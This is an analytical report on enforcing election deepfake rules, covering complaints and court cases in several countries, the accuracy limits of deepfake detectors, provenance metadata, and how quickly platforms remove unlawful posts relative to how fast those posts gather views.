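The Colorado secretary of state's office took one of these disputes to a hearing, which CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) called the first of its kind. The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, was campaigning against a tax measure that the Democratic state senator Cathy Kipp had sponsored. In June 2026 it published a 45-second video in which an AI-generated Kipp, working as a supermarket cashier, refused to give a customer change because the money was going to education. A small line of text appeared for about three seconds: "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" Kipp complained on 5 August, exactly 90 days before the election and so the first day of the legal window (Wilson, *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law*, 2026).

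The office's Elections Division took up the case in September and argued that the institute had failed to include the clear disclaimer the law requires. The hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the label was too small and too brief. He still dismissed the complaint because he decided that the video was satire or parody, which Colorado's law exempts. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported the dismissal on 25 November, three weeks after voters approved the tax measure. Two other deepfake complaints were awaiting review in Colorado.

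In Texas, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, Vikki Goodwin, filed a criminal complaint in September against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. His ads showed an AI-generated Goodwin at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state bans such ads within 30 days of an election, so the ban for the 3 November election began on 4 October. Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign took the ads down and called them "obvious parody". Walker, writing in early October, mentions no charges.

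Other candidates could only send letters from their lawyers. Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat running for Congress in Wisconsin, sent one to Representative Derrick Van Orden over a video in which a fake version of her said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Van Orden responded publicly with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". In North Carolina, Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to the Republican state senator Michael Lee, but the state has no law against AI in campaign ads.

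None of these disputes is known to have led to a penalty. This is partly because some campaigns labeled their ads, and a proper label makes an ad legal in most states with a law. But compliance can't be the main explanation if Goldin is right that many campaigns left the labels out.

Court orders don't directly explain much either, because they had stopped enforcement of deepfake bans or disclaimer rules only in California and Hawaii and against one committee in Montana. The rest of the roughly 31 states with such laws could still apply them. The orders' indirect effect may be larger, since an official who starts a case now risks a federal lawsuit over the whole law. Montana's commissioner dropped his three complaints when he faced such a lawsuit.

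Official reluctance to enforce these laws is harder to establish. Colorado's Elections Division was willing to pursue a think tank over a three-second label. A Texas prosecutor would have had to charge Patrick, the sitting lieutenant governor, weeks before an election. Most prosecutors would probably hesitate to do that, but Patrick's ads may have run too early to break the law.

The wording of the laws seems to explain most of the known cases. The Colorado complaint failed because of the satire exemption, the Texas one depends on when the 30 days begin, and Bichler had no state law to use. The candidates and groups put out these ads under their own names, so identifying the culprit, which is often impossible in South Korea, was not the obstacle.

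Legislators can't easily fix these laws by wording them more precisely. Hawaii's legislature rejected requests to exempt satire, and its law did not survive in court. Colorado's law exempts satire and parody but doesn't define either term, so the first campaign to face a hearing could use the exemption to excuse a label that was too small to comply.

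## Can authorities identify AI-generated material?

The American campaigns released their AI ads under their own names, so there was rarely much doubt that AI had made them. Officials who monitor social media often have less evidence, perhaps only an anonymous clip that looks slightly odd. Some of them now use a detector, a program that estimates how likely it is that AI made or altered a recording.

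### How detectors work

Developers train a detector on recordings known to be authentic or fake, and the program learns patterns that separate the two groups. One common type judges a new video by scoring a few dozen still frames and averaging the results. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the program flags a video. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic recordings.

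The patterns that reveal a fake change as fakes improve. *LITE* (2026), a paper on deepfake detection, says early detectors looked for particular faults, such as odd blinking or warped faces, while later ones learned from data what to look for. Many older fakes came from generative adversarial networks, which pit two AI models against each other and often leave visible distortions. Newer image generators mostly use diffusion, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise and leaves fewer obvious faults.

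South Korea's National Forensic Service and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute built Aegis, the NEC's main detector, to recognise the output of diffusion models. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025), their partners included a company that generates AI faces and voices. NEC staff run Aegis on videos they can't easily judge by eye and compare its results with those of other models.

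The interior ministry and the forensic service prepared a related model for the June 2026 local elections. It grew out of a December 2025 contest with 268 teams, and Say Hi Korean reported that the NEC would receive the five best models. Ahn describes a "global" analysis, which examines the flow of the whole video, running together with a "local" analysis, which looks for traces of manipulation in particular areas, such as the face. Combining them makes sense because a face swap changes only part of a real recording, so the altered part may clash with the rest, while a fully generated scene has no authentic part to clash with. It is unclear how much the ministry's model has in common with Aegis.

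### What "92% accurate" leaves out

The ministry said that its model correctly classified about 92% of the items in validation tests. Ahn's report of the announcement does not say what material the ministry used in those tests or what kinds of mistakes the model made.

An election authority also needs to know a detector's sensitivity, which is the share of AI-generated items it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of authentic items it wrongly flags. In a test with equal numbers of fake and authentic videos, a detector that catches 85% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the authentic videos is 92% accurate. A detector that catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly flags 15% of the authentic videos is also 92% accurate, but using it would lead to 15 times as many false accusations. And if 92% of the test videos were fake, a program that labeled every video fake would also be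 92% accurate.

The choice of test material matters too, because detectors do best on the kinds of fakes they have seen before. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that many detectors learn traces specific to one dataset instead of general evidence of manipulation. For example, if all the fakes in a dataset had gone through the same editing software, a detector could score well just by recognising the software. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) starts from the premise that scores on standard tests keep rising without a matching improvement on the deepfakes people encounter. It examines how much of such a test a general-purpose model can solve without forensic training.

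### Tests on real political fakes and newer generators

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of mostly American political incidents. All the items had circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Some were authentic images that people had wrongly called deepfakes.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic item. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. The best detectors from universities and governments reached about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but every detector had trouble with real political material.

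AUC is a different measure from accuracy, but it limits how accurate a detector can be. A detector with an AUC of 74% can't be more than about 87% accurate on an equal mix of fake and authentic videos, at any threshold. So none of the academic or government detectors could have matched the ministry's 92% on an equal mix of these videos.

Political fakes are hard to detect partly because social networks shrink uploaded images, which destroys fine detail that a detector could use. This is probably why most of the images in the database were only 720p or 480p. Many political fakes also show several people, mix real and generated elements, or change only the background, while many detectors analyze mainly faces.

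An earlier test, Deepfake-Eval-2024, used fakes that people had shared on social media during 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half of their AUC on this material, which would leave even a very good detector close to chance. It also reports that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the results were well below the figures in vendors' marketing.

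Videos from the newest generators are even harder to detect. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of one person speaking in public and made 2,420 matching fakes with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Nine published detectors had AUCs between 76% and 94% on an older collection of fakes, but between 44% and 70% on the new clips.

Two of the detectors were also tested on clips from both open-source and commercial generators, and they scored 35% and 48% on those from the commercial generators. A score below 50% means that the detector tended to rate real clips as more likely to be fake than the fake ones, so an official would have done better by guessing at random.

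All nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test results partly reflect outdated training material. The test did not include Aegis or the ministry's model, which may do better because their developers had newer generators in mind. But nobody has published a test of either on this kind of material.

Evidence from Brazil is thinner, but it also suggests that detection tools are unreliable. The fact-checking agency Lupa and FAAP, a university in São Paulo, studied at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026. Detection tools "frequently failed" to identify them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election*, an AI-generated summary. The summary doesn't name the tools or give their failure rates, so officials can't use it to choose between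 them. *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found that current detectors perform poorly on faked voices in Brazilian political speech. The detectors' results depended more on which program made the fake and how much of the recording it altered than on who was speaking.

### How well people do

People watching the clips made by Shykula and colleagues recognised only 52.6% of the fakes and mistook 24.0% of the real clips for fakes. They had recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other recent collections. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis of 56 studies that found human accuracy was near chance.

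Election monitors have more to go on than these viewers, who saw only five seconds of silent video. A monitor can listen to the voice, look at who posted the clip and check where the candidate was that day. That last check would have been enough to expose the pictures of South Korean candidates in prison cells.

Even so, the NEC's procedure starts with a person looking at the post, and a fake that seems unremarkable to that person never reaches Aegis. This matters most for believable fakes, such as one of a candidate making a slightly unwise remark at a real event.

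### Searching three million posts

If an authority ran every post through a detector instead of relying on people to suspect fakes, it would get a huge number of false alarms. Deepfakes make up a tiny share of posts, so even a low error rate on authentic posts would flag many of them by mistake.

If 3 million posts included 300 deepfakes, a detector with 92% sensitivity and an 8% false positive rate would flag 276 of the deepfakes and about 240,000 authentic posts. About one flag in 870 would be correct. At one minute per flag, ten people working 40 hours a week would need ten weeks to check them all, which is longer than most election campaigns.

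For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most 276 authentic posts, a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or roughly one in 11,000. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes the detector miss more AI-generated posts. Measuring a false positive rate that low would also require testing the detector on tens of thousands of authentic posts.

The same detector is far more useful on material that already looks suspicious. Agência Brasil's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reports that Lupa collected 314 suspicious items from social networks and messaging apps between 16 and 26 August 2026 and found that 282 used AI. The table shows how the imaginary detector would perform on those items.

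| Material screened | False positive rate | AI items flagged | Authentic items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million posts, 300 of them deepfakes | 8% | 276 | About 240,000 | 0.1% |
| The same posts | 0.009% | 276 | About 276 | 50% |
| Lupa's 314 suspicious items, 282 of them made with AI | 8% | About 259 | About 3 | 99% |

The detector's precision rises from 0.1% to 99% without any change to the program. The NEC is therefore sensible to have people view material before software checks it, even though this misses fakes that look ordinary. For the same reason, a program that has a high success rate on posts monitors have already picked out may still be unable to search a whole social network.

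Combining several detectors could help. If the NEC had five models, each with 92% sensitivity and an 8% false positive rate, and flagged a post only when all five classified it as AI-generated, it would catch about 198 of the 300 deepfakes with only about ten false alarms. That calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. Real detectors are often trained on similar data, and all of them could misclassify the same badly compressed phone video. The gain would therefore be smaller, perhaps much smaller, and measuring it would require testing the models together.

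Expert examination, the last step in the NEC's procedure, can't cover large numbers of posts. The forensic service's analysis model handled 15 cases in the first half of 2025, according to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes* (2025). In one, it found subtle discrepancies in the voice of a presidential candidate who appeared to say things they had never said. Even if all 15 cases concerned the election, that is one case for every 700 posts the NEC asked sites to delete. In Brazil, the university laboratory Recod.ai received 20 suspect videos in all of 2025 and had analysed about ten in the first months of 2026, as its coordinator told Pesquisa FAPESP (2026). Experts can settle an important dispute, but officials will give most posts only a quick look, with or without a program's help.

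### The British pilot

The United Kingdom ran a large search for deepfakes during its May 2026 elections. The Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign finance and oversees elections, worked with a Home Office innovation unit to monitor online posts in England, Scotland and Wales. They looked for fake audio and video that misled people about the voting process or falsely depicted candidates. A human analyst had to review every possible deepfake before the commission acted. The commission did not remove posts itself, but it could ask platforms to do so.

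Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, gave the results at a party conference that October. AI analysed about 3 million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these to be "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police, according to Ball (2026) in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. Rangarajan said the posts did not have a very big effect.

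The system produced few false alarms. It flagged about one post in 20,000, so if it examined each of the 3 million, its false positive rate was below 0.005%, which is better than the rate needed in the example above. But a program can achieve such a low rate by flagging only the most blatant fakes, or by ignoring any post that does not mention a candidate. The figures don't include the deepfakes it missed. The pilot found most of the seriously misleading posts if there were 12 among the 3 million, but only 1% of them if there were 1,000.

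The figures also don't show how often the detector correctly identified deepfakes. Only 10 of its 147 flags (7%) led to a referral, but the other 137 may not all have been mistakes. Some could have been AI-made jokes or harmless videos that staff saw no reason to report. If every flagged item was a deepfake, the detector's precision was 100%.

Checking a random sample of the unflagged posts would be a slow way to find the deepfakes the system missed. At one deepfake per 10,000 posts, staff would have to examine about 10,000 posts to find one. It would be more practical to take a separate list of deepfakes that journalists and candidates had found among the same posts, and check how many the system had flagged. If it had flagged 12 out of 20, its sensitivity to that sort of fake would be about 60%. Its sensitivity to fakes that nobody had noticed would still be unknown.

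A poll suggests that people saw far more AI material than 147 items might imply. The Independent's *UK faces ‘democratic emergency’ as 16 million see political deepfakes online* (2026) reported that 30% of adults said they had encountered political deepfakes or AI-generated content before the elections. Opinium surveyed 2,005 adults between 30 April and 6 May, according to its *AI, elections and online misinformation*. However, the poll doesn't measure what the pilot missed. Respondents could have been wrong about what they saw or counted harmless AI content, and a few popular videos might account for millions of viewers.

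### A warning within three hours

The commission now wants to tell candidates and parties about a significant deepfake within three hours of someone posting it. Rangarajan chose three hours because "that's the sort of time for it to go viral". This target is much harder to meet than India's three-hour deadline, which starts only when notice is given, because the system must find the post and an analyst must review it within that time.

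Rangarajan called the approach "perpetrator neutral". Tracing the maker of a deepfake can take weeks or months, so the commission would leave that for later and concentrate on letting the candidate respond. He had in mind a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, appeared to announce that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled. A candidate who learns of such a video quickly can publish a denial without waiting for a platform or a court.

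This plan does not require the commission to prove that AI made the video, because Connolly would have known that she had not withdrawn. The plan works less well for a recording of a private conversation, where voters may not believe the candidate's denial and may want independent evidence. Rangarajan doubted that his organisation was the right one to do large-scale monitoring and said others could do it better.

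### Provenance data

Provenance data can identify AI material without guessing from its appearance. A generator can attach metadata that names the program used and sign it cryptographically so that software can detect later changes. Content Credentials is a widely used standard for this signed metadata. A generator can also add a watermark, which may be a visible logo or a pattern in the image or sound that software can read but people don't notice.

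Checking for a valid signature from an AI video generator should raise very few false alarms in a search of 3 million posts, a big advantage over using a detector, because ordinary recordings don't carry one. But a genuine speech could still be flagged if a program used to clean up its sound recorded that it used AI.

The data are easily lost, however. A screenshot or screen recording creates a new file without the original metadata, and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload. Cropping can remove a logo, and heavy editing can damage a hidden watermark. People who run an open-source generator on their own computers can often turn off the marking.

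Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's 2026 Elections Are Its First Real Stress Test for AI Regulation* describes Santos, a Brazilian creator of AI political videos who sells a $20 online course. The course teaches students to write scripts with ChatGPT, make very realistic images with Google's Veo 3 and remove the watermarks that identify the result as AI-generated. The removal tools came from another platform, so Google's safeguard worked only while the video stayed on Google's platform.

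A file with no provenance data could be a genuine recording, a fake from a generator that adds no marks, or a fake that has lost its marks. Lin and colleagues warn that systems such as Content Credentials could lead people to trust misleading content that is unmarked. They mention fakes made with ordinary editing software, which would carry no AI mark even if every AI company cooperated. Provenance data can help an official confirm that a post was made with AI, but an authority that searched only for marked files would mostly find people who had not tried to hide their use of AI.

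### Deciding what is unlawful

Once an official knows that AI made a post, a labelling rule is fairly easy to apply. In its August collection, Lupa found 37 AI-made items on candidates' official accounts that carried no indication of AI use. For these, the TSE would mainly need to check whether an exemption applied.

Other rules require much more judgment. Bortolon (2026), in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*, reported on videos, with 7.4 million views on TikTok, in which AI-generated "voters" declared which presidential candidate they supported. Brazil's definition of a deepfake covers fictional people, so a realistic invented voter could break the ban even with a label. But a judge would have to decide whether the voter looked real enough and whether the video was electoral propaganda, as in Flávio Bolsonaro's case.

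Satire is difficult for similar reasons. An official might recognise a joke from its caption, the account's earlier posts or a reference to that week's news, but a detector that looks for traces of manipulation cannot pick up any of these. The same video can also be a joke on one account and a deception on another, as with the Harris parody that Musk shared.

South Korea's forensic service hopes to automate some of this. One of its officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that it was preparing Aegis to analyse whether someone had made content with malicious intent. A program might learn to recognise insults or humiliating scenes, but the NEC would still need to know why somebody posted them. The 90-day ban also doesn't depend on malice. An admirer's realistic video of a candidate rescuing a child could violate it, while a cruel fake by someone with no interest in the election might not.

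## Is material removed before most people have seen it?

Posts often stay up for days after the NEC decides they are unlawful and asks a site to delete them. In February 2026, member of parliament Jung Heeyong released NEC data that put the average removal time at 3.5 days on South Korean platforms and 13.6 days on foreign ones. Another 11,105 posts were still online, some after nearly four years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*.

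The removal times cover 251,379 posts that broke election law during four campaigns between 2022 and 2025, not only deepfakes. About 70% of the posts broke the rules on publishing opinion polls. Only 10,898 (4%) were deepfakes, the sum of the NEC's 388 deepfake requests from 2024 and its 10,510 from 2025. News websites carried the most posts (108,255). An editor can probably fix an article about a poll much faster than a foreign company can deal with a request about an anonymous video, so the domestic average may be a poor guide to how quickly deepfakes are removed.

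The Asia Business Daily also doesn't say whether the averages are measured from the time of posting or from the NEC's request. They presumably leave out the 11,105 posts that were still up, since those have no removal time.

The published shares of posts not removed are 10.3% on X, 9.5% on Facebook and Instagram, and 7% on YouTube, but these don't match the published counts. By the counts, X had left up 11.8% of posts (1,374 of 11,615), Meta's two platforms 10.5% (8,338 of 79,671), and YouTube 8.1% (202 of 2,503). The NEC may have calculated the rates from different totals, which would have to be 10–15% larger than the published ones. The foreign platforms did badly on either set of figures. X, YouTube and Meta's platforms had 37% of the posts the NEC detected and 89% of those still online.

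Outsiders can't easily check these figures with the platforms. Edaily (2026) reported in October that when the South Korean government asked platforms how they handled false information, five domestic companies sent data and four foreign ones did not reply.

### How quickly a post gets its views

Whether 3.5 days is too slow depends on how quickly people see a post. In a simple model where the rate of new views halves every h hours, a post gets a share of 1 − 2^(−t/h) of its total views in the first t hours. The table shows that share for several values of h.

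| Views halve every | 3 hours | 12 hours | 1 day | 3.5 days | 13.6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 79% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 hours | 29% | 75% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 24 hours | 8% | 29% | 50% | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 days | 1% | 5% | 9% | 29% | 74% |

For *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets. The median tweet got half of its first day's views within 80 minutes. In another sample, only 5.5% of tweets added more than 50% to their views between the first day and the third. But most tweets have tiny audiences, and the median tweet in that sample had seven views after about half an hour. The study did not account for tweets that go viral days later, and an election commission worries mainly about posts that spread unusually well.

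News articles are probably a better guide to content that people share for a day or two. *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (2013) found that the average news story took 8 hours to get half its visits, and the average in-depth article took 20. So 6 to 24 hours is a reasonable range for h on most social networks. YouTube videos last longer. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) followed videos on controversial topics for 120 days and found that most were still getting views at the end, long after people had stopped tweeting about them. The table's figure of seven days for such a video is only a guess.

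If h is 6 or 24 hours, deleting a post after 3.5 days prevents at most 9% of its views, and deleting it after 13.6 days prevents almost none. Foreign platforms may still have prevented many views, because their 13.6 days is an average, and a few very slow removals can raise an average a lot. Suppose a platform deletes nine posts after an hour and a tenth after 136 days. Its average is about 13.6 days, but if h is 24 hours and all ten posts would otherwise have received the same number of views, it has prevented 87% of the views. The median time from posting to removal for deepfakes would be much more informative, but the NEC does not appear to have published it.

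The model does not hold for reposted material. When a popular account shares an old video, views rise again instead of fading, and a copy on another network gets its own audience. The table therefore understates the value of deleting a post early, which also prevents reposts, and overstates the value of deleting the original late, because the copies stay up.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts that reposted what they saw (*Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*). Removal times varied randomly around an average. Removal cut views of illegal content by at least 95% when that average was under nine hours, and by about 60% when it was a day. When the average was more than 46 days, removal made no difference.

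The simple model, with removal times that vary in the same way, also gives a 60% cut at one day if h is about 25 hours. But it then predicts a cut of only about 80% at nine hours, compared with 95% in the simulation. Reposting is the most likely reason for the gap. The simulation may still overestimate the cut for deepfakes, since it assumes that a deleted post disappears from every user's feed. On a real network, someone who has saved the video can upload it again.

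Truong and colleagues also used the platforms' reports to an EU database in 2024 to estimate how long illegal content stayed up before it was removed. Half of the illegal content that was eventually removed was gone after about 4 days on TikTok, 21 on Facebook, 60 on Instagram and 198 on YouTube. These estimates are rough and cover illegal content of every kind. Yet most platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between being notified of a post and acting on it. If both sets of figures are right, most of the delay comes before anyone notifies the platform. A deadline that starts with a notice, like India's three-hour limit, can't shorten that earlier delay.

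### Slovakia, September 2023

The oldest and best-documented late attack came on 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election. In a fake recording that circulated that day, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk to the journalist Monika Tódová about buying votes. The International Press Institute's *Fake Voices of Europe* uses the file's metadata to date it to 10:04 that morning. It reports that Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted the recording on his Telegram channel at 12:05, and that Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put it on Facebook at 15:05.

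Tódová received a link at about 15:20. Her newspaper, Denník N, called the recording a hoax at 15:58, and the police warned about manipulated recordings at 16:41. A fact-checker at the news agency AFP, which checks Facebook posts for Meta, started work at 15:45 and published his findings just before 22:00.

*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reports that the recording had more than 100,000 views on Facebook, about half of them through Marček's posts, and over 13,000 on Harabin's channel. It also reached at least 30,000 people on Instagram, and some voters got it in chain emails with a transcript attached, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*.

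Slovakia's media regulator alerted Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to the recording, and they blocked or deleted copies. But Facebook only attached a warning to Marček's posts. In November those posts were still up, and the recording was still on Telegram. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told the International Press Institute: "The damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days."

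The newspaper issued its denial 53 minutes after the first Facebook post, but *Beyond the deepfake hype* notes that the recording still went viral.

### Buenos Aires, May 2025

A fake video of Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, appeared on X on the night of 17 May 2025, hours before polls opened. Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls* reported that Macri denounced it on his own account and blamed people close to President Javier Milei's party. A La Nación report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Libertarian accounts spread fake news and a fake video of Mauricio Macri* (2025) also links the accounts that spread it to the government.

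Lospennato's alliance complained to the city's electoral tribunal at 22:57. The tribunal's staff confirmed that nine accounts on X had posted the video, and the judges signed their order between 2:43 and 2:49 the next morning, less than four hours after the complaint. Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires' *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025) shows that they did not wait for a forensic report. They treated the video as false at that stage because Lospennato had plainly not resigned and Macri had publicly denied the video.

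The judges gave X two hours from notification to delete the posts, and the alliance's lawyers had to draft and deliver the notice themselves. If they had done so immediately and X had used the full two hours, the posts would have come down just before 5 am, before anyone could vote. The order doesn't show whether that happened. It also covered only the posts the alliance had identified, not copies elsewhere.

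Fakes of Macri circulated again during the national legislative elections that October, as did fakes of another politician, Jorge Taiana. The fakes led to judicial investigations, according to the OECD's *Argentine Justice Investigates AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Targeting Political Candidates During 2025 Elections* (2025), an AI-generated summary.

### Ireland, October 2025

On a Tuesday, three days before Ireland's presidential election, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake news bulletin reporting that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It imitated a bulletin by RTÉ, the public broadcaster, and a fake correspondent said that her rival Heather Humphreys would now become president automatically. The "AI" in the account's name might count as a partial disclosure.

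The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reported that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and that people shared it nearly 200 times. Osborne's *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* reported almost 30,000 views. The Irish Post reported that the account's videos had nearly 200,000 views in total and that earlier ones had stayed online for days.

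When Meta removed the video, it had reached 75% of its potential audience if h was 6 hours, or 29% if h was 24 hours. For values of h in that range, removal prevented between 10,000 and 72,000 further views on Facebook. The figure may be towards the top of that range, because the video circulated overnight and Meta removed it on Wednesday, when more people would have been awake to watch it. Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reported that the video had also been viewed tens of thousands of times on X, where Meta's decision had no effect.

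Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online". RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'* quotes him as happy with the speed of the response. His satisfaction is hard to reconcile with the 12 hours the video spent on Facebook. If his staff did catch it within minutes, officials knew about it for nearly all of that time.

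It is unclear whose complaint led Meta to act. The Irish Times reported that Meta acted after a newspaper contacted it, while the Irish Examiner mentioned concerns raised by the commission. The media regulator was also in touch with the platforms, but its chairman told the committee that asking for removal was not its role.

Most fakes get much less attention than this one. FuJo, a media research institute at Dublin City University, studied how platforms responded to items reported to them during an Irish election. The platforms generally dealt with reports within 24 hours, but many items stayed active for days. The platforms acted on half the AI-generated items and on only 13 of the 85 items flagged as electoral disinformation.

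### How long officials should spend checking

A platform could remove posts much faster if it deleted whatever an election commission asked it to, but commissions make mistakes. On 13 April 2020, two days before a parliamentary election, the election commission in the South Korean city of Daejeon asked the operator of an online women's community to delete three posts. The commission said the posts illegally insulted people because of their sex in connection with a party or candidate. One post criticised the press for singling out two women among the many candidates with criminal records.

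The operator sued. On 11 December 2025, more than five years after the election, South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that none of the posts had broken the rule and sent the case back to the appeals court, which had sided with the commission. None of the posts involved AI, but a mistaken request about a supposed deepfake could take just as long to correct.

Officials can use the view model to judge when careful checking is worth the delay. Suppose an official can judge a post in 15 minutes or check it properly in three hours. If the post is new and h is six hours, it will have had 3% of its eventual views after the quick look and 29% after the proper check. If the post has already been up for five days, it has had about 97% of its views even with h at 24 hours, so another three hours make little difference. Officials should deal with new, fast-spreading posts first and take more time over old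 ones. A fixed deadline gives platforms the same amount of time in both cases.

The NEC seems to have enough people to do this. In late May 2026, its 440 monitors were making about 210 deletion requests a day, roughly one for every two monitors. But they must also check many posts that turn out to be lawful, and the work probably doesn't arrive evenly.

Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms immediately delete only obviously illegal content. Platforms could limit the spread of doubtful posts while checking them, for example by not recommending them. If a post turns out to be lawful, the platform can restore its normal reach, although the post may have missed the hours when most people would have seen it.

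### Answering a fake instead of deleting it

Deleting a fake, even immediately, doesn't help people who have already watched it. A public correction can help them, and it is often faster than deletion. Denník N published its denial less than an hour after the first Facebook post, and Macri's came before the tribunal's order. The British Electoral Commission's plan to warn candidates within three hours also relies on corrections being faster than deletion.

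A candidate can deny a false report of their withdrawal more convincingly than a private conversation like the one in the Slovak recording. AFP's fact-checker needed six hours to consult experts and identify passages where the intonation sounded unnatural. His report was far more useful to a doubtful voter than Šimečka's denial, but by then most of the day had passed.

Election silence rules can also hinder a response, because they restrict journalists and candidates who obey the law, while an anonymous account can ignore them. Slovakia's 48-hour ban on election coverage had just begun when the recording appeared. The Macri video also came out during a legal campaign silence, according to a bill in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2025).

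A correction may also miss the people who saw the fake. Brazil's electoral court can partly remedy this. In serious cases, an electoral lawyer told Correio Braziliense, it can make a platform show the official correction free of charge, with the same reach and targeting as the unlawful post. The platform still has to wait for a court order. It then generally has up to two hours to respond to a removal order, and less around voting day. Lindbergh Farias and Instagram, however, had 24 hours to take down the football video.

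Election authorities can correct some claims without waiting for a court or a fact-checker. Lospennato's alliance asked the tribunal to state publicly that no list had withdrawn. The judges did so in the same order that dealt with X, nearly four hours after the complaint. They could have published that statement as soon as they had checked the list of candidates, and decided the harder questions about the video later.

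## How does banned material get round the rules, and can platform duties stop it?

Election rules anticipate material like the fake Macri and Connolly videos, which were false news about a real politician, posted in public just before a vote. It is harder to enforce the rules against other material, which may be made by someone with no tie to a campaign, circulate in private chats or on a service based abroad, or go up before the regulated period. It can also reappear after a platform has deleted it. Brazil's best-known AI character of 2026 was in public view and a news organisation had identified her maker, but the law still offered no quick way to deal with her.

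### Dona Maria

Dona Maria is an AI-generated character, an elderly Black woman who complains on social media about food prices, American tariffs and President Lula. Daniel Cristiano dos Santos, who sells a $20 course on making AI videos, generates her with Google's Gemini and Flow. BBC Brasil revealed that he was a 37-year-old Uber driver from the countryside of Rio de Janeiro, according to Tech Policy Press.

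One video, in which she calls Lula a slug, got more than 8 million views and 20,000 comments, and most people who reacted seemed to think she was real. At least 12 videos passed 1 million views, so the total is at least 19 million. The profile reached 100 million people by one estimate, but that is nearly half of Brazil's population, so the figure may include many people more than once.

Santos denies having an electoral purpose, and he did have a financial motive. He spent about $4 on each video and said he earned around $200 a month from Instagram. He told the BBC that outrage spreads well, while a video that is too truthful and lacks a "spicy edge" does not. His denial matters legally because Brazil bans deepfakes made to help or harm a candidacy. A judge would have to infer that purpose from what the character says.

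In April 2026 three parties in Lula's coalition asked the TSE to suspend the profiles. OECD's *Brazilian Political Parties Seek Suspension of AI-Generated Disinformation Profile* (2026), an AI-generated summary, names them as the PT, PV and PCdoB. They argued that the profiles amounted to early campaigning, distorted the facts and didn't clearly disclose the use of AI.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the ban covered her. Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém, of the research institute IRIS, asked whether a character who imitates no real person is a deepfake. Fernando Neisser, an electoral lawyer, called the illegality "evident" because the ban applies to everyone, not only candidates and parties. Article 9-C favours Neisser on whether the ban covers invented characters, since it expressly includes fictitious people. It is less clear on whether a stream of complaints about the government counts as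 electoral propaganda.

There is also a free-speech argument against suspending the character, because Santos could lawfully say most of the same things about Lula in his own name. The character adds the false impression that a woman from a group that largely supports Lula has turned against him. A prominent label would remove much of that impression and leave the opinions online, so the complaint about missing disclosure seems easier to justify than a suspension.

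The case went to Justice Estela Aranha and was still pending in mid-May. By July a lower court, the regional electoral court in Alagoas, had ordered the removal of a post in which a similar character, an AI-generated "grandma of the backlands", backed a politician known as JHC (Gullino, 2026, *Justiça Eleitoral barra personagem criada por IA*). That case was easier because the character told people how to vote.

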